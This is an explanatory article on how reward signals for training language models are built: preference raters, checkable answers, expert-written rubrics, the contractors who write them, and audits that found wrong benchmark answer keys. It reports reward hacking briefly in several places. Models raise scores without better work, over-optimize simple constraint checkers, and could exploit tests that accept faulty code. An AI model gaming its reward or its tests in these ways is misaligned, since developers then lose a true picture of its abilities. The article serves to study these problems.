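# Expert-written rubrics and who decides what a language model is rewarded for

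## How human judgment becomes a training reward

A large language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Its developer first trains it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. After this stage, the model can continue almost any document, but it makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a Meta model that was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continued with the right name, then rambled about governors, executive orders and notes on the calendar.

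After a language model's initial training, developers train it further so that people can use it. A growing share of this further training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, each answer gets a score, and developers use the scores to adjust the model. The score, or reward, represents someone's view of what makes a good answer. For several years developers got that view mostly from people who compared finished answers. Since 2024 they have relied more on problems that a program can check and on marking criteria, many of them written by doctors and other paid specialists.

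### From prompt to update

Training runs in cycles. In each cycle, the developer's software draws a prompt, such as an algebra problem, from a collection that somebody has assembled. The model writes an answer, called a rollout. Because the model picks each token partly at random, it can write many different rollouts for the same prompt. Each rollout receives a reward, which is a single number. In a step called the update, an optimization algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, so that the tokens of well-rewarded rollouts become more likely and those of badly rewarded ones less likely.

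Lambert contrasts this kind of training with older reinforcement learning, where an action changes the situation the learner faces next. Here, the model's answer usually ends the episode, the next prompt comes from the collection whatever the answer was, and the reward covers the answer as a whole. An essay with one bad paragraph gets a single score that doesn't show which paragraph was bad. Whoever chooses the prompts also decides what the model practices.

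How much an answer changes the model depends on the rewards of the other answers to the same prompt. Much of the work on rubrics uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in which the model writes a group of answers to one prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Suppose the model writes eight answers to the algebra problem, two of them right (reward 1) and six wrong (reward 0). The average is 0.25, so the right answers score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, and the update makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Many developers therefore keep only problems that the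 model solves some of the time, between 20 and 80% in Lambert's account. Similarly, an item in a summed score has no effect if every answer earns it or none does, because subtracting the average cancels it out.

Training increases whatever the reward measures, including things nobody meant to reward. Lambert describes the reward in preference training as at best a proxy, and developers commonly add a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. The usual measure of drift, the KL divergence, compares the probabilities that the original and updated models assign to text. Many developers have dropped the penalty for long training runs on problems with checkable answers, because the reward there is harder to exploit.

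### Where the number comes from

In the older method, a rater sees a prompt with two or more answers and picks the best, which is called a preference comparison. The developer collects many thousands of these comparisons and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every answer has a hidden quality score and that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. A difference of 0 gives even odds, and a difference of 1 gives A about a 73% chance. Training fits the scores to the raters' choices, and the reward model can then score new answers without a rater. OpenAI set the pattern in 2022 with InstructGPT. It trained the reward model on comparisons from 33,000 prompts, then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts.

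A rater makes a downstream decision, a choice about a particular finished answer. That choice affects later answers only through the reward model, which is trained on all the raters' choices together, so no single rater has much effect. The developer makes upstream decisions, before the model produces the answers they will affect: which prompts to use, whom to hire as raters and what to tell them. These decisions can matter a good deal, so preference training is not a plain vote. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* that Anthropic largely let its raters apply their own intuitions about what is helpful or harmful, whereas OpenAI selected raters partly for their agreement with its own researchers.

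Wolfe complains in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that developers also lose fine control over the criteria with this method, because the criteria exist only as a pattern across many choices. The reward model may also learn the wrong pattern, such as favoring longer responses or a certain layout.

A program computes a verifiable reward by matching the model's final answer to a known one or by running tests on the model's code, so no one has to read the response. In *Tulu 3* (2024), researchers at the Allen Institute for AI kept the objective of preference training but replaced the reward model with a checking function. According to Lambert, one of the researchers, they first considered naming the method after "ground truth" but chose "verifiable" because a test can confirm a piece of code even when many different solutions would pass.

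The best-known case is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For the first version of that model, the developer added two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct result and one for putting the answer in the required format. The developer chose not to use neural reward models on reasoning tasks because it had observed that they were susceptible to reward hacking in large training runs, in which the model being trained finds ways to raise the score without doing the task better.

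Under this scheme, people decide in advance which problems to include, what the correct result is, and what the program will accept as a match, but nobody judges the individual answers. Counting a correct result and a tidy format equally is also a human judgment. How strongly such judgments shape the trained model is uncertain. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods, cites experiments in which random and even incorrect rewards could substitute for correct ones for some models, so an improved test score after training does not prove that the content of the reward produced it.

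Most requests to a language model have no reference answer that a program can check a response against. Rubrics are an attempt to mark these responses too. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, for marking answers to a prompt, and each criterion is one item that an answer either meets or does not meet. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics to educational measurement, where they also make a marker's tacit standards explicit. In reinforcement learning, the marker is usually a judge model, a language model that decides whether an answer meets each criterion. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines the reward as a weighted sum, in which the mark on each criterion is multiplied by its weight and the results are added.

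Lambert reprints a rubric for a prompt that requests five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit on ancient mysteries. The first criterion requires exactly five artifacts, and the fifth requires the answer to convey intrigue and mystery. Both are tagged "Hard Rule", but the judge model can check the first by counting, while the fifth requires a judgment on which two careful readers could differ.

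Rubrics therefore divide influence over the reward in a way that neither of the older methods allows. The rubric author, a specialist or quite often another language model, decides what counts and how much. The judge model then decides whether each answer meets each criterion. The developer chooses the author and the judge, along with the prompts and the formula that combines the marks.

Rubrics are closely related to constitutions, which are lists of principles that a developer writes once for all prompts. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, a language model compared two answers using a principle from such a list, and its choices replaced human ones. Shan and Shao treat a constitution and a rubric as the same kind of object at different levels of generality. That seems right about how they are written, but a principle such as "avoid harm" leaves nearly all the judgment to whoever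 applies it, while a criterion for a single medical question can leave very little.

### Discretion

Discretion is the room a person or model has to decide which answer is better when the instructions do not settle it. Buyl and colleagues take the idea from legal theory. A judge has to apply general law to cases its drafters did not foresee, and a rater choosing the better of two answers is in much the same position, except that the rater gives no reasons and there is no appeal.

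They make the idea measurable by checking which of two answers each principle in a list favors. If at least one principle favors one answer and none favors the other, the principles agree and the rater has nothing left to decide. If two principles favor different answers, they conflict, and the rater must rank them. If no principle favors either answer, the rater may choose for any reason or none.

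In one example of conflicting principles, a user with no work experience wants to invent some for a résumé and get a job as a lawyer. One answer asks whether the résumé is bad because the user has not done the things it claims, and the other offers to help fix it. Principles about the common good and about not posing as a professional adviser favor the first answer, while "be helpful" favors the second. The human rater chose the first. Given the same pair, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also chose it, but DeepSeek-V3 did not.

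Buyl and colleagues took their measurements on two public collections of human preference comparisons about safety: the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, with 2,354 test pairs, and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF, with 16,422. They took 21 principles from an earlier project on public input into AI, including "be helpful", "reject cruelty" and "protect free speech". Paying people to apply 21 principles to nearly 19,000 pairs would have been too expensive, so they used GPT-4o as the oracle. For each pair and principle, it picked the answer that fitted the principle better or reported that neither clearly did.

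The principles conflicted in about 15 to 20% of pairs. In the rest, they either favored the same answer or favored neither. When they favored the same answer, human raters still chose the other one in 28.9% of cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call this "discretion arbitrariness".

The name is stronger than the evidence supports. Neither dataset comes with a full list of the principles behind it, and the 21 principles were added later, so the raters were departing from guidance they had never been given. The principles also count as agreeing when only one favors an answer and the other twenty favor neither, and each principle favored neither answer in more than half the pairs. GPT-4o was also the model that judged which answer each principle favored. When it picked the better answer overall, it went against the agreed principles less than 1% of the time, far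 less than any other rater, human or model, which Buyl and colleagues attribute to it agreeing with itself. The 28.9% therefore measures how often raters in one dataset departed from one model's reading of one list, and the share of pairs where principles conflict depends on the same list and model. It still seems safe to conclude that written principles this broad leave many comparisons open, and that the raters used their own discretion in making these ones.

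Raters in HH-RLHF were somewhat consistent in how they resolved conflicts between principles. They tended to favor the principles against conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and to override "be helpful" and "protect free speech", though no principle won every time. Reward models trained on these choices learned much of this ranking, but the language models then trained against those reward models did not. On a scale where 0% means the same order as the human ranking and 100% means the reverse, one language model scored 71% on HH-RLHF and another scored 44%, both slightly worse than before training. If this held generally, it would be a serious problem for using rewards to pass on human judgment.

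These results should be read with caution, however, because Buyl and colleagues tested the language models by asking them to choose between two ready-made answers, whereas training had rewarded the models for writing their own. Razeghi (2026) argues more generally in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that a fixed set of answer pairs cannot show how often a model would ask a clarifying question, refuse, or trade one principle against another in text it generates itself.

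Razeghi also infers from the measurements that if the principles do not determine the label, something else in the process does, perhaps the instructions to raters, a rule for breaking ties or the way the developer combines votes. Discretion removed from one stage may well have moved to another.

Rubrics seem to leave raters less discretion. Buyl and colleagues argue that it takes less discretion to say whether an answer helps with illegal activity than to say which of two answers is "more harmless", and a good rubric criterion is narrower still. A rubric's weights also settle conflicts in advance. If accuracy carries five points and reassurance two, the rubric author has already ranked them, and no rater has to choose. A rater whose principles don't cover a case still picks an answer for some reason, but two answers that differ only in ways a rubric omits get the same marks, so training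 ignores the difference. The author's omissions therefore have effects too, and they are harder to find than a badly worded criterion.

### The change of 2024 and 2025

Researchers had trained language models on checkable answers since 2022, but at small scale and often with some loss of the models' other abilities. The larger change took about a year, beginning in 2024, when Mu and colleagues at OpenAI showed that short rules in ordinary language could be used directly as rewards for safe behavior. They called these "rule based rewards", a name that is now confusing because many papers use it for rewards that a program computes. In November 2024, *Tulu 3* introduced the term "verifiable rewards" for rewards based on checkable answers. OpenAI's o1 and, slightly later, *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025 made the method famous, and developers across the industry adopted it. HealthBench, a test of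 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, appeared later in 2025. It was followed by *Rubrics as Rewards*, in which Gunjal and colleagues trained models on rubric scores in medicine and science.

Preference-based reward models are still used alongside the newer methods. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, reports that the last training stage of DeepSeek-R1 brought them back for helpfulness and safety, alongside rule-based rewards for reasoning. A current model's behavior may come from preferences, rules and rubrics together, which makes it difficult to say whose judgment produced any particular habit.

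Rubrics appear to put influence over a model in fewer hands and earlier in the process, since one person can write a list of criteria before any answer exists, replacing many small choices between finished answers. But the developer may still hold most of that influence, because it hires the author, picks the prompts and can change the criteria's weights, much as it used to pick the raters. When a criterion is as loose as "conveys a sense of intrigue", the judge model effectively determines what meets it, after the answer is written. How influence is divided among the developer, rubric author and judge model depends on details of the work, starting with whom the developer hires and what it tells them to write.

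## Recruiting specialists and telling them what to write

Developers find many of their rubric authors through data companies, which recruit contractors, organize their work and sell the results. Scale AI became known for labeling images for self-driving cars and later supplied ratings of chatbot answers. Surge AI became its main rival. Mercor, founded in 2023 as a hiring platform, moved into training data because many AI developers were asking it for professionals. Its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic.

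Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a joint feature by The Verge and New York Magazine, is the best inside account of a project. It draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. One of them, identified by the pseudonym Katya, was a content marketer who had lost her work to AI. Mercor added her to a chat channel where hundreds of people were already writing prompts, ideal answers and checklists of criteria. Managers referred to the buyer only as "the client", and nobody told her what the project was for.

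*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026), published on the Chinese news site ifeng in October 2026, is a translation of Dzieza's feature, so it is not independent evidence. The blog Almost Social (2026) had already quoted the feature on March 10, and the projects the feature describes mostly ran in 2025.

### The developer's order

People across the industry described the same pattern to Dzieza. A developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry, say, and pays a data company to find chemists. The chemists write until there is enough for a batch, and the project stops while the developer checks how the batch affects its model. The developer may then ask for more, ask for something slightly different, keep only the organic chemists, or switch to another supplier.

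People in the data industry told Josh Dzieza and Hayden Field, for *Feeding the machine* (2025), that developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run, with millions of criteria in total. Rough estimates from investors and insiders put spending on training data at more than $10 billion in 2025, the vast majority of it from about five companies.

The developer ordering the criteria also chooses which occupations get them. Suppliers told Dzieza and Field that demand is highest for work that is both valuable and fairly easy to check, with software engineering first, then finance and consulting. Law is also in demand but has proved harder to check. Some orders are more specific. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) relayed reports that OpenAI was using former investment bankers to teach a model entry-level Wall Street work and Juilliard students to teach one to compose.

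Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* gives a rough picture of the gaps in AI testing. By the company's count, only 208 of 923 US occupations have a task with at least five prompts in the 29 tests of AI models it examined. That includes 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations, but only 12 of 89 occupations for healthcare practitioners. The count is based on tests rather than orders for training material, and Mercor sells the material that would fill the gaps, but it does show how uneven the attention to different occupations is.

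The buyer or the data company often chooses the tasks within an occupation too. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, explained how the company chooses tasks for its own test, the AI Productivity Index, in *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, an episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler recorded in October 2025. Mercor surveys hundreds of people in an industry about how they divide their time between activities such as client meetings, research and analysis. It then asks experts for prompts and rubrics in proportion to those shares. Foody argues that time is the best available proxy for economic value. Under this method, a task that takes a consultant five minutes a month would get little weight, even if the consultant considers it the most important part of the job.

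### Who gets to write

Applicants to Mercor fill in a form and then talk to an AI interviewer, whose questions depend on their field, according to Fortune (2026). Staff then review the result. One applicant, Katya, was interviewed by a male voice called Melvin, which asked specific questions about her résumé. A few weeks later Mercor offered her a job, on condition that she sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

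The companies advertise their contractors' credentials. Surge AI mentions Supreme Court litigators, Mercor mentions Goldman Sachs analysts, and Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with degrees. These are the companies' own statements about their pools of contractors, and they don't show who writes a given rubric. Many of the workers Dzieza met had taken the work because their usual work had dried up. Others do it on the side, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report.

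Pay and timing narrow the pool further. When Katya joined a third project, much like her first, she had to do a harder task in the same time for $8 an hour less. Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed said that demands rose and pay fell as projects went on, and that new recruits replaced people who couldn't keep up. A specialist with a secure practice has little reason to stay under those conditions. The criteria may therefore come disproportionately from people with the credentials but not enough other work, though this reporting includes no count of them.

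The buyer's taste can also affect who is suitable. Foody told the podcast's host, the economist Tyler Cowen, that for poetry Mercor would look not only for poets with long academic training but also for people who can write widely read work and know what the product's users would like to see. He acknowledged that this sometimes differs from what the top 1 percent of experts would call good. If Mercor recruits on that basis, it takes a position on what good poetry is before any poet writes a criterion.

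Research teams that publish their methods tend to describe tighter selection. For *ProfBench* (2025), a test of professional knowledge, a supplier recruited people with a PhD, an MBA or equivalent work experience. Each person could contribute at most five tasks, which was meant to keep the prompts varied and also limited any one contributor's influence. For *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), the researchers used native speakers of each dialect, verified their credentials, screened them, and trained them in the project's categories of criteria.

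### The brief

Mercor's contracts forbid workers to describe their projects except in general terms, so the instructions that developers use for training are mostly not public. Published tests are the closest comparison. Their makers had reason to present their process as careful, and commercial projects may be less careful.

The templates in these projects are strict about form. The experts who wrote criteria for *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, gave each one a whole-number weight from −10 to 10, excluding 0. Each level of weight had a prescribed meaning. For instance, 4 to 7 was for criteria that strengthen an answer but aren't strictly required. Negative weights were for faults, such as discussing section 355 of the US tax code when it is irrelevant to the question. For *Xpertbench* (2026), experts revised a language model's first draft and used weights from 1 to 10,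 with no rule about how many criteria could have high weights. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026), each criterion had a written justification, a weight from 1 to 5 and, where appropriate, the medical guideline behind it.

Within such a template, the specialist decides which facts an answer needs, which mistakes deserve a penalty, and how bad it is to leave out a warning compared with getting a figure slightly wrong. A developer's staff would struggle to make these decisions. Foody says that in many areas of law the right approach is unwritten and known only to experts. Foody sells access to those experts, but the claim is plausible, and it is the best reason to think that specialists have real influence.

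The specialist has less freedom over the prompt. Developers sometimes want rubrics only for requests that their model can't yet handle, so Mercor asks workers for "stumpers", prompts that make the model fail. The clinical researchers kept a task only if three leading models averaged below 0.60 on its rubric, and the Arabic project revised or discarded any prompt that a model answered perfectly. This filtering suits training, but a doctor who thinks some routine question matters most can't write criteria for it if the model already does well by the existing standard.

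The requirement to stump the model can also leave a specialist without work. A worker with a master's degree in linguistics told Dzieza that he had been submitting three or four rubrics a week until late in 2025, when the models became so hard to stump that he was lucky to finish one. His colleagues had the same trouble, and the project ended. When he spoke to Dzieza, he had been out of work for five months.

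Sometimes several people split the work on one item. Katya wrote the prompt, the ideal answer and the criteria, but Dzieza also found people who wrote only the ideal answer from someone else's rubric, and others who only graded rubrics. In what Mercor calls world-building, one team invents a company's emails, slide decks and forecasts, and another team uses them to stump a model and then writes the rubrics. In the Arabic project, the rubric writers fixed the positive criteria before scoring, then read each model's answer and added penalties for the errors they found.

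Authors also use language models for some of the work, which the data companies forbid. Mercor had cut one retail expert's time per task from eight hours to three and a half. She admitted asking two chatbots how to write a prompt they couldn't answer, then asking another to make it sound more human. This was probably not an isolated case, since employees of data companies told Dzieza they constantly have to screen out AI-written work. A credential check at the start would not prevent it.

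### Review and acceptance

Other contractors usually review the criteria before the developer receives them. ProfBench's reviewers marked each criterion as one to keep or improve, and they marked 41.4% for improvement at some stage. The researchers take this as a sign of high standards, but it also shows how much reviewers can influence a text that carries a specialist's authority. Xpertbench's reviewers sent criteria back until every problem was resolved, so whoever decided what counted as a problem had the final say.

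The clinical researchers had a second clinician check each rubric for medical soundness, weights and missing criteria, and they describe the result as specialty consensus. A second clinician's agreement helps, but "second opinion" would be a fairer name. For PRBench, an independent expert read the finished rubrics and agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. That is reassuring about the criteria that were included, but it doesn't show whether the expert would have chosen different ones.

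Workers on commercial projects face pressures that are missing from published accounts of methods. Chris, a television writer who worked for Mercor, said that when workers asked for guidance, a manager might reply with a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and the words "Use your judgment". Workers who got it wrong could be dismissed. On Surge AI's platform, workers often learn that the company has dropped them only when they find no tasks on their screen, with no reason given. Rubric writers in this position have discretion, but they also have a strong incentive to guess what the reviewer wants. Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, said that projects can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change and that many complaints came from workers who expected full-time jobs.

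The developer ultimately decides whether a batch has helped, whether to order more and what to do with the items it has bought. The workers Dzieza describes could not tell whether anything they had written was used in training.

### How much the authors control

Cowen raised the worry about authors with Foody, saying that contemporary poets may not be in charge, but that he distrusts their taste and didn't like giving them so much leeway. Foody had already said that the balance between expert taste and users' taste was "really up to" the researchers and product leaders at the labs, with Mercor as their partner. This is a company statement that clients would like to hear, but it fits what the workers describe.

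The workers argue that they carry out a brief whose purpose they can't see. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry for about a decade, told Dzieza that "the power is all on one side" because workers can't talk about what they have done. But McMullen was speaking mainly about bargaining, and workers with little bargaining power can still have strong influence over content. For example, a chemist working on poor terms who gives a missing safety step the highest weight decides what the reward will penalize, even without knowing who the client is.

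Secrecy prevents the chemist from directing that influence. The chemist doesn't know whether the criterion will train a tutor for schoolchildren or an assistant for industrial laboratories, and so can't adapt it to its use or refuse to write it for one of them. The chemist also can't see the other rubrics. If they all reward brevity, one that rewards a full explanation will have little effect, and its author will never find out.

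The claim that authors hold the power therefore seems true of single items but not of the collection. Specialists decide what counts as a serious error in an answer about a drug interaction, for example, but developers decide whether there will be fifty such questions or none, what form they will take, and which specialists will be asked back. A direct test would be to give several specialists the same brief, see how far their criteria differ, and then give the same people a different brief. If changing the brief made a bigger difference than changing the specialist, the workers' description would be close to the whole truth.

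### Earlier raters

Developers used to be more open about selecting people for their judgment. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork. Its researchers had candidates flag sensitive texts and rank several answers to the same prompt, then measured how often the candidates agreed with the researchers' labels. They also scored candidates' written replies to sensitive requests and asked which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers used about 75% agreement as a guideline but made the final choice subjectively.

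OpenAI also gave those raters instructions. While they were producing training data, it told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluations it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Unlike Katya, who didn't know who the client was, they could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

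Screening the suppliers' raters may not have mattered much, at least for comparing models' answers. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers without the screening test, and these raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. Both groups clearly preferred the new model's answers to those of the older GPT-3.

A developer can't easily run the same test on a tax lawyer, because its researchers can't rank tax advice reliably enough to check the lawyer's rankings against their own. It has to rely on credentials and on whether the work passes review. This probably gives specialists more say over what a model is rewarded for than preference raters had, and makes it matter more which specialists the data company happens to find.

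Users, however, seem to have lost some influence over the questions. The prompts in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning all came from OpenAI's customers, so the model trained on things people had asked. On a project like Katya's, a contractor makes up the question in a field the developer has chosen.

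## Writing problems that a program can check

Some of the problems that developers buy or collect have an answer that a program can check. The reward is then in effect a rubric with one criterion. Human judgment goes into writing the problem, including choosing its subject and difficulty, and a mistake there affects every response the program grades.

### Subjects and problems

Ease of checking limits which subjects can be used. *Tulu 3* used math and exact instruction-following because both were fairly simple to verify. Its 29,946 prompts consisted of 7,473 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, 7,500 competition problems from MATH, and 14,973 requests with a checkable constraint, such as a minimum length. It measured the results with tests of the same three kinds. Scores on those tests rose, but the average across all its tests did not always rise.

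DeepSeek covered more subjects a few months later. For *DeepSeek-R1*, it assembled about 26,000 math problems, 17,000 programming-competition problems, 8,000 bugs to fix, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine, so the model practiced finding numbers and formulas. Nearly half the science questions were about chemistry, and less than a sixth were about physics.

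*Olmo 3* (2025), also from the Allen Institute, describes a more recent reinforcement learning mix of about 105,000 prompts: 30,186 math problems, the same number of requests with constraints, 23,110 programming problems and 21,387 general chat prompts, for which a judge model scored the responses. The researchers chose the proportions partly from short trial runs on single datasets. They gave slightly more weight to math and instructions, where training seemed most effective, but did not have the resources to test every combination. Training only on requests with constraints made the model better at following constraints but worse on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat.

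Most of these problems came from existing collections. Someone who wrote an old competition problem therefore has a small influence on the reward, though they wrote it for students and may never learn that a developer used it.

No single person wrote the requests with constraints. For *Tulu 3*, software drew an instruction at random from an older dataset and attached a constraint from a fixed list. Each type of constraint had its own checking function, which checked only the constraint, so a response of the right length that ignored the request would still earn the reward. The researchers found that models could over-optimize on these prompts.

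### The accepted answer and its form

Someone has to decide which answers the program will accept. For the GSM8K problems, the *Tulu 3* program compared the last number in the response with the answer key, so a response that reached the right answer and then mentioned a different number would fail. *Olmo 3*'s math checker uses SymPy, software for symbolic algebra, which can recognize that x(x + 2) and x² + 2x are the same.

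Multiple-choice questions avoid the matching problem but reward lucky guesses. DeepSeek's science questions had four to eight options, so a blind guess would be right 12.5% to 25% of the time, and training would reinforce whatever reasoning came before a correct guess.

The developer also sets the size of the reward. In *Tulu 3*, a correct answer earned 10 points, a figure the researchers took from pilot experiments and did not tune further. A response that hit the length limit before finishing received an equal penalty of 10 points.

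### Tests for code

For a programming problem, a set of test cases defines what counts as good code. DeepSeek's hidden tests covered speed as well as correctness, so a correct but slow solution could fail. *Olmo 3* tried two rules for turning test results into a reward. The first gave a reward equal to the fraction of tests passed, and the second gave a reward only if every test passed. Code that passes nine tests out of ten gets 0.9 under the first rule and nothing under the second.

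A language model often writes the tests too. Before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek collected 7,655 competition problems whose original tests were not public, and had an earlier model write programs to generate new tests. DeepSeek then checked these tests against submissions from outside the model. It discarded tests that correct submissions failed, then selected tests that exposed faults in incorrect submissions.

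*Olmo 3* used a weaker check for several of its code collections. A model rewrote each problem and wrote both a solution and the tests. The software kept the problem if the solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and deleted the tests that the solution failed. Suppose the solution passes nine tests out of ten. Deleting the tenth is an improvement if that test is wrong. But if the solution has a bug, the software has deleted the only test that caught it, and the other nine will accept the same bug from the model being trained.

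### The difficulty filter

Before training, the *Olmo 3* researchers had their smaller model generate eight rollouts for each prompt and removed the prompts it got right more than five times out of eight (62.5%), since these were too easy. During training, the software also skipped any group of rollouts with identical rewards, which excluded problems the model never solved. For the larger model, the researchers started from the smaller one's filtered set to save time and computing power, so the smaller model's results helped determine which problems the larger one trained on.

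The filter can also raise the share of wrong answer keys. A model will rarely match a wrong key, so an easy problem with a wrong key looks hard. If 50 of 1,000 problems have wrong keys, and the filter removes 475 of the other 950 as too easy but keeps all 50, the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 9.5%. Removing problems that the model never solves would help, but only with wrong keys that no rollout happens to match.

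### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

The best evidence on how often specialists get their own answers wrong comes from benchmarks, which are tests for comparing models. For one benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 2,500 very hard questions from specialists in many fields. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that favored questions that stumped leading models, much as Mercor's projects do. Reviewers did not have to verify a question's full rationale if that would take more than five minutes. This combination is risky because a question with a wrong answer key will almost always stump a model.

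In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, used human experts and its own AI tools to check the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It concluded that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers, give or take 3.7 points. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* calls these answers "incorrect or misleading", which is a slightly stronger claim because published research can be wrong too.

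One of the disputed questions is how long a pharmacist may use a single-dose ampule, a small sealed container, after opening it in a sterile environment. The answer key gives one hour. FutureHouse read the US standard as allowing an hour for vials but requiring immediate use for ampules, and an independent expert agreed. Another question is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The expected answer is oganesson, but people have made only five atoms of it, and it may not be a gas.

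The exam's makers, Phan and colleagues, did their own review and estimated expert disagreement at 15.4% for the whole exam and about 18% for a subset on biology, chemistry and health. They argued that such rates are normal for tests at this level and that physicians often disagree on complex questions. They reported that the 18% would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, a rule they considered closer to FutureHouse's method.

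The two sides are therefore closer than 29 and 18 suggest, although they looked at somewhat different questions. Much of the remaining dispute is about how many experts it takes to overturn an answer. This also matters for training, because a program needs a single answer key even where experts are divided, so the author's opinion is treated as the right answer.

A later and larger audit passed far fewer questions. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 as released, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The other 73% did not necessarily have wrong answers. The researchers accepted a question only if they saw no serious ambiguity, some revisions fixed the wording or the worked solution, and the uncertain group includes questions outside their expertise.

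Models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had been faulty. Some of that gain may be circular, because the reviewers used models' attempts to help identify the faulty questions.

### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model sees a report of a bug or a missing feature and must change the project's code, and a program then runs tests that the model has not seen. The project's developers wrote these tests to check their own change and had no reason to allow for other solutions. In 2024, OpenAI paid software engineers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

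That review missed many faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they found. The reviewers judged that 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious faults in the tests or the description. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description never mentioned.

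In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another, the tests cover three bugs that the project's developers fixed together, but the description mentions only one.

The 59.4% applies to tasks that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up. That is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full set, and the true figure for all 500 could be higher. The audit was also likely to miss tests that accept bad code, because a model would tend to pass those. Such tests may be worse for training, since the model can learn to exploit them.

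OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks whose tests should have been almost impossible to pass. In its written reasoning for one task, the model recalled a parameter from the project's release notes. The tests required that parameter, but the task description didn't clearly ask for it. Training a model on this task would reward answers that used the remembered name and give no reward to an equally good solution worked out from first principles.

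Neither audit gives an error rate for a training set. The exam's questions were meant to be at the limit of what models could do, and OpenAI picked the tasks most likely to be broken. Grade-school word problems that researchers have used for years probably have far fewer errors. But few training sets get six reviewers per item, and DeepSeek built its bug-fixing problems in much the same way as SWE-bench, from real issues and unit tests. It seems reasonable to expect the same kinds of fault in training sets, but nobody outside the developers can estimate the rates well.

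### What a wrong key does in training

A wrong answer key can change a model when used in training, whereas on a benchmark it only lowers a good model's score by a mark. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 40, but its author forgot to halve the result and entered 80. The model writes 16 rollouts, of which twelve reach 40 and four make the author's mistake and reach 80.

Because the key is wrong, the program gives the four wrong rollouts a reward of 1 and the twelve correct ones 0, for an average of 0.25. *Olmo 3* subtracts the average without dividing by the standard deviation, so each wrong rollout scores +0.75 and each correct one −0.25, and the update makes the mistake more likely. With the right key, the average would have been 0.75 and each score would have had the same size but the opposite sign, +0.25 for correct rollouts and −0.75 for wrong ones.

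The model solves this problem about 75% of the time. With the right answer key, the filter would probably have removed it before training as too easy, because that rate is above *Olmo 3*'s limit. The wrong key lowers the apparent success rate to 25%, so the problem stays in.

If no rollout had arrived at 80, all the rewards would have been zero and the problem would have had no effect on the model. A wildly wrong answer key therefore mostly wastes computing time. The dangerous errors in a key are those the model sometimes makes too, such as a common arithmetic slip or a widespread misconception.

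Developers can find possible errors in a question or its answer key by checking whether most rollouts, such as 12 out of 16, agree on an answer that differs from the key. Zhai and colleagues used a similar check, with eight attempts per question from several models, and found that the models' confidence was strongly associated with such errors. But the majority can also be wrong, particularly on hard problems, so someone still has to decide whether the author's answer or the models' answer is correct.

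### Improvement from wrong rewards

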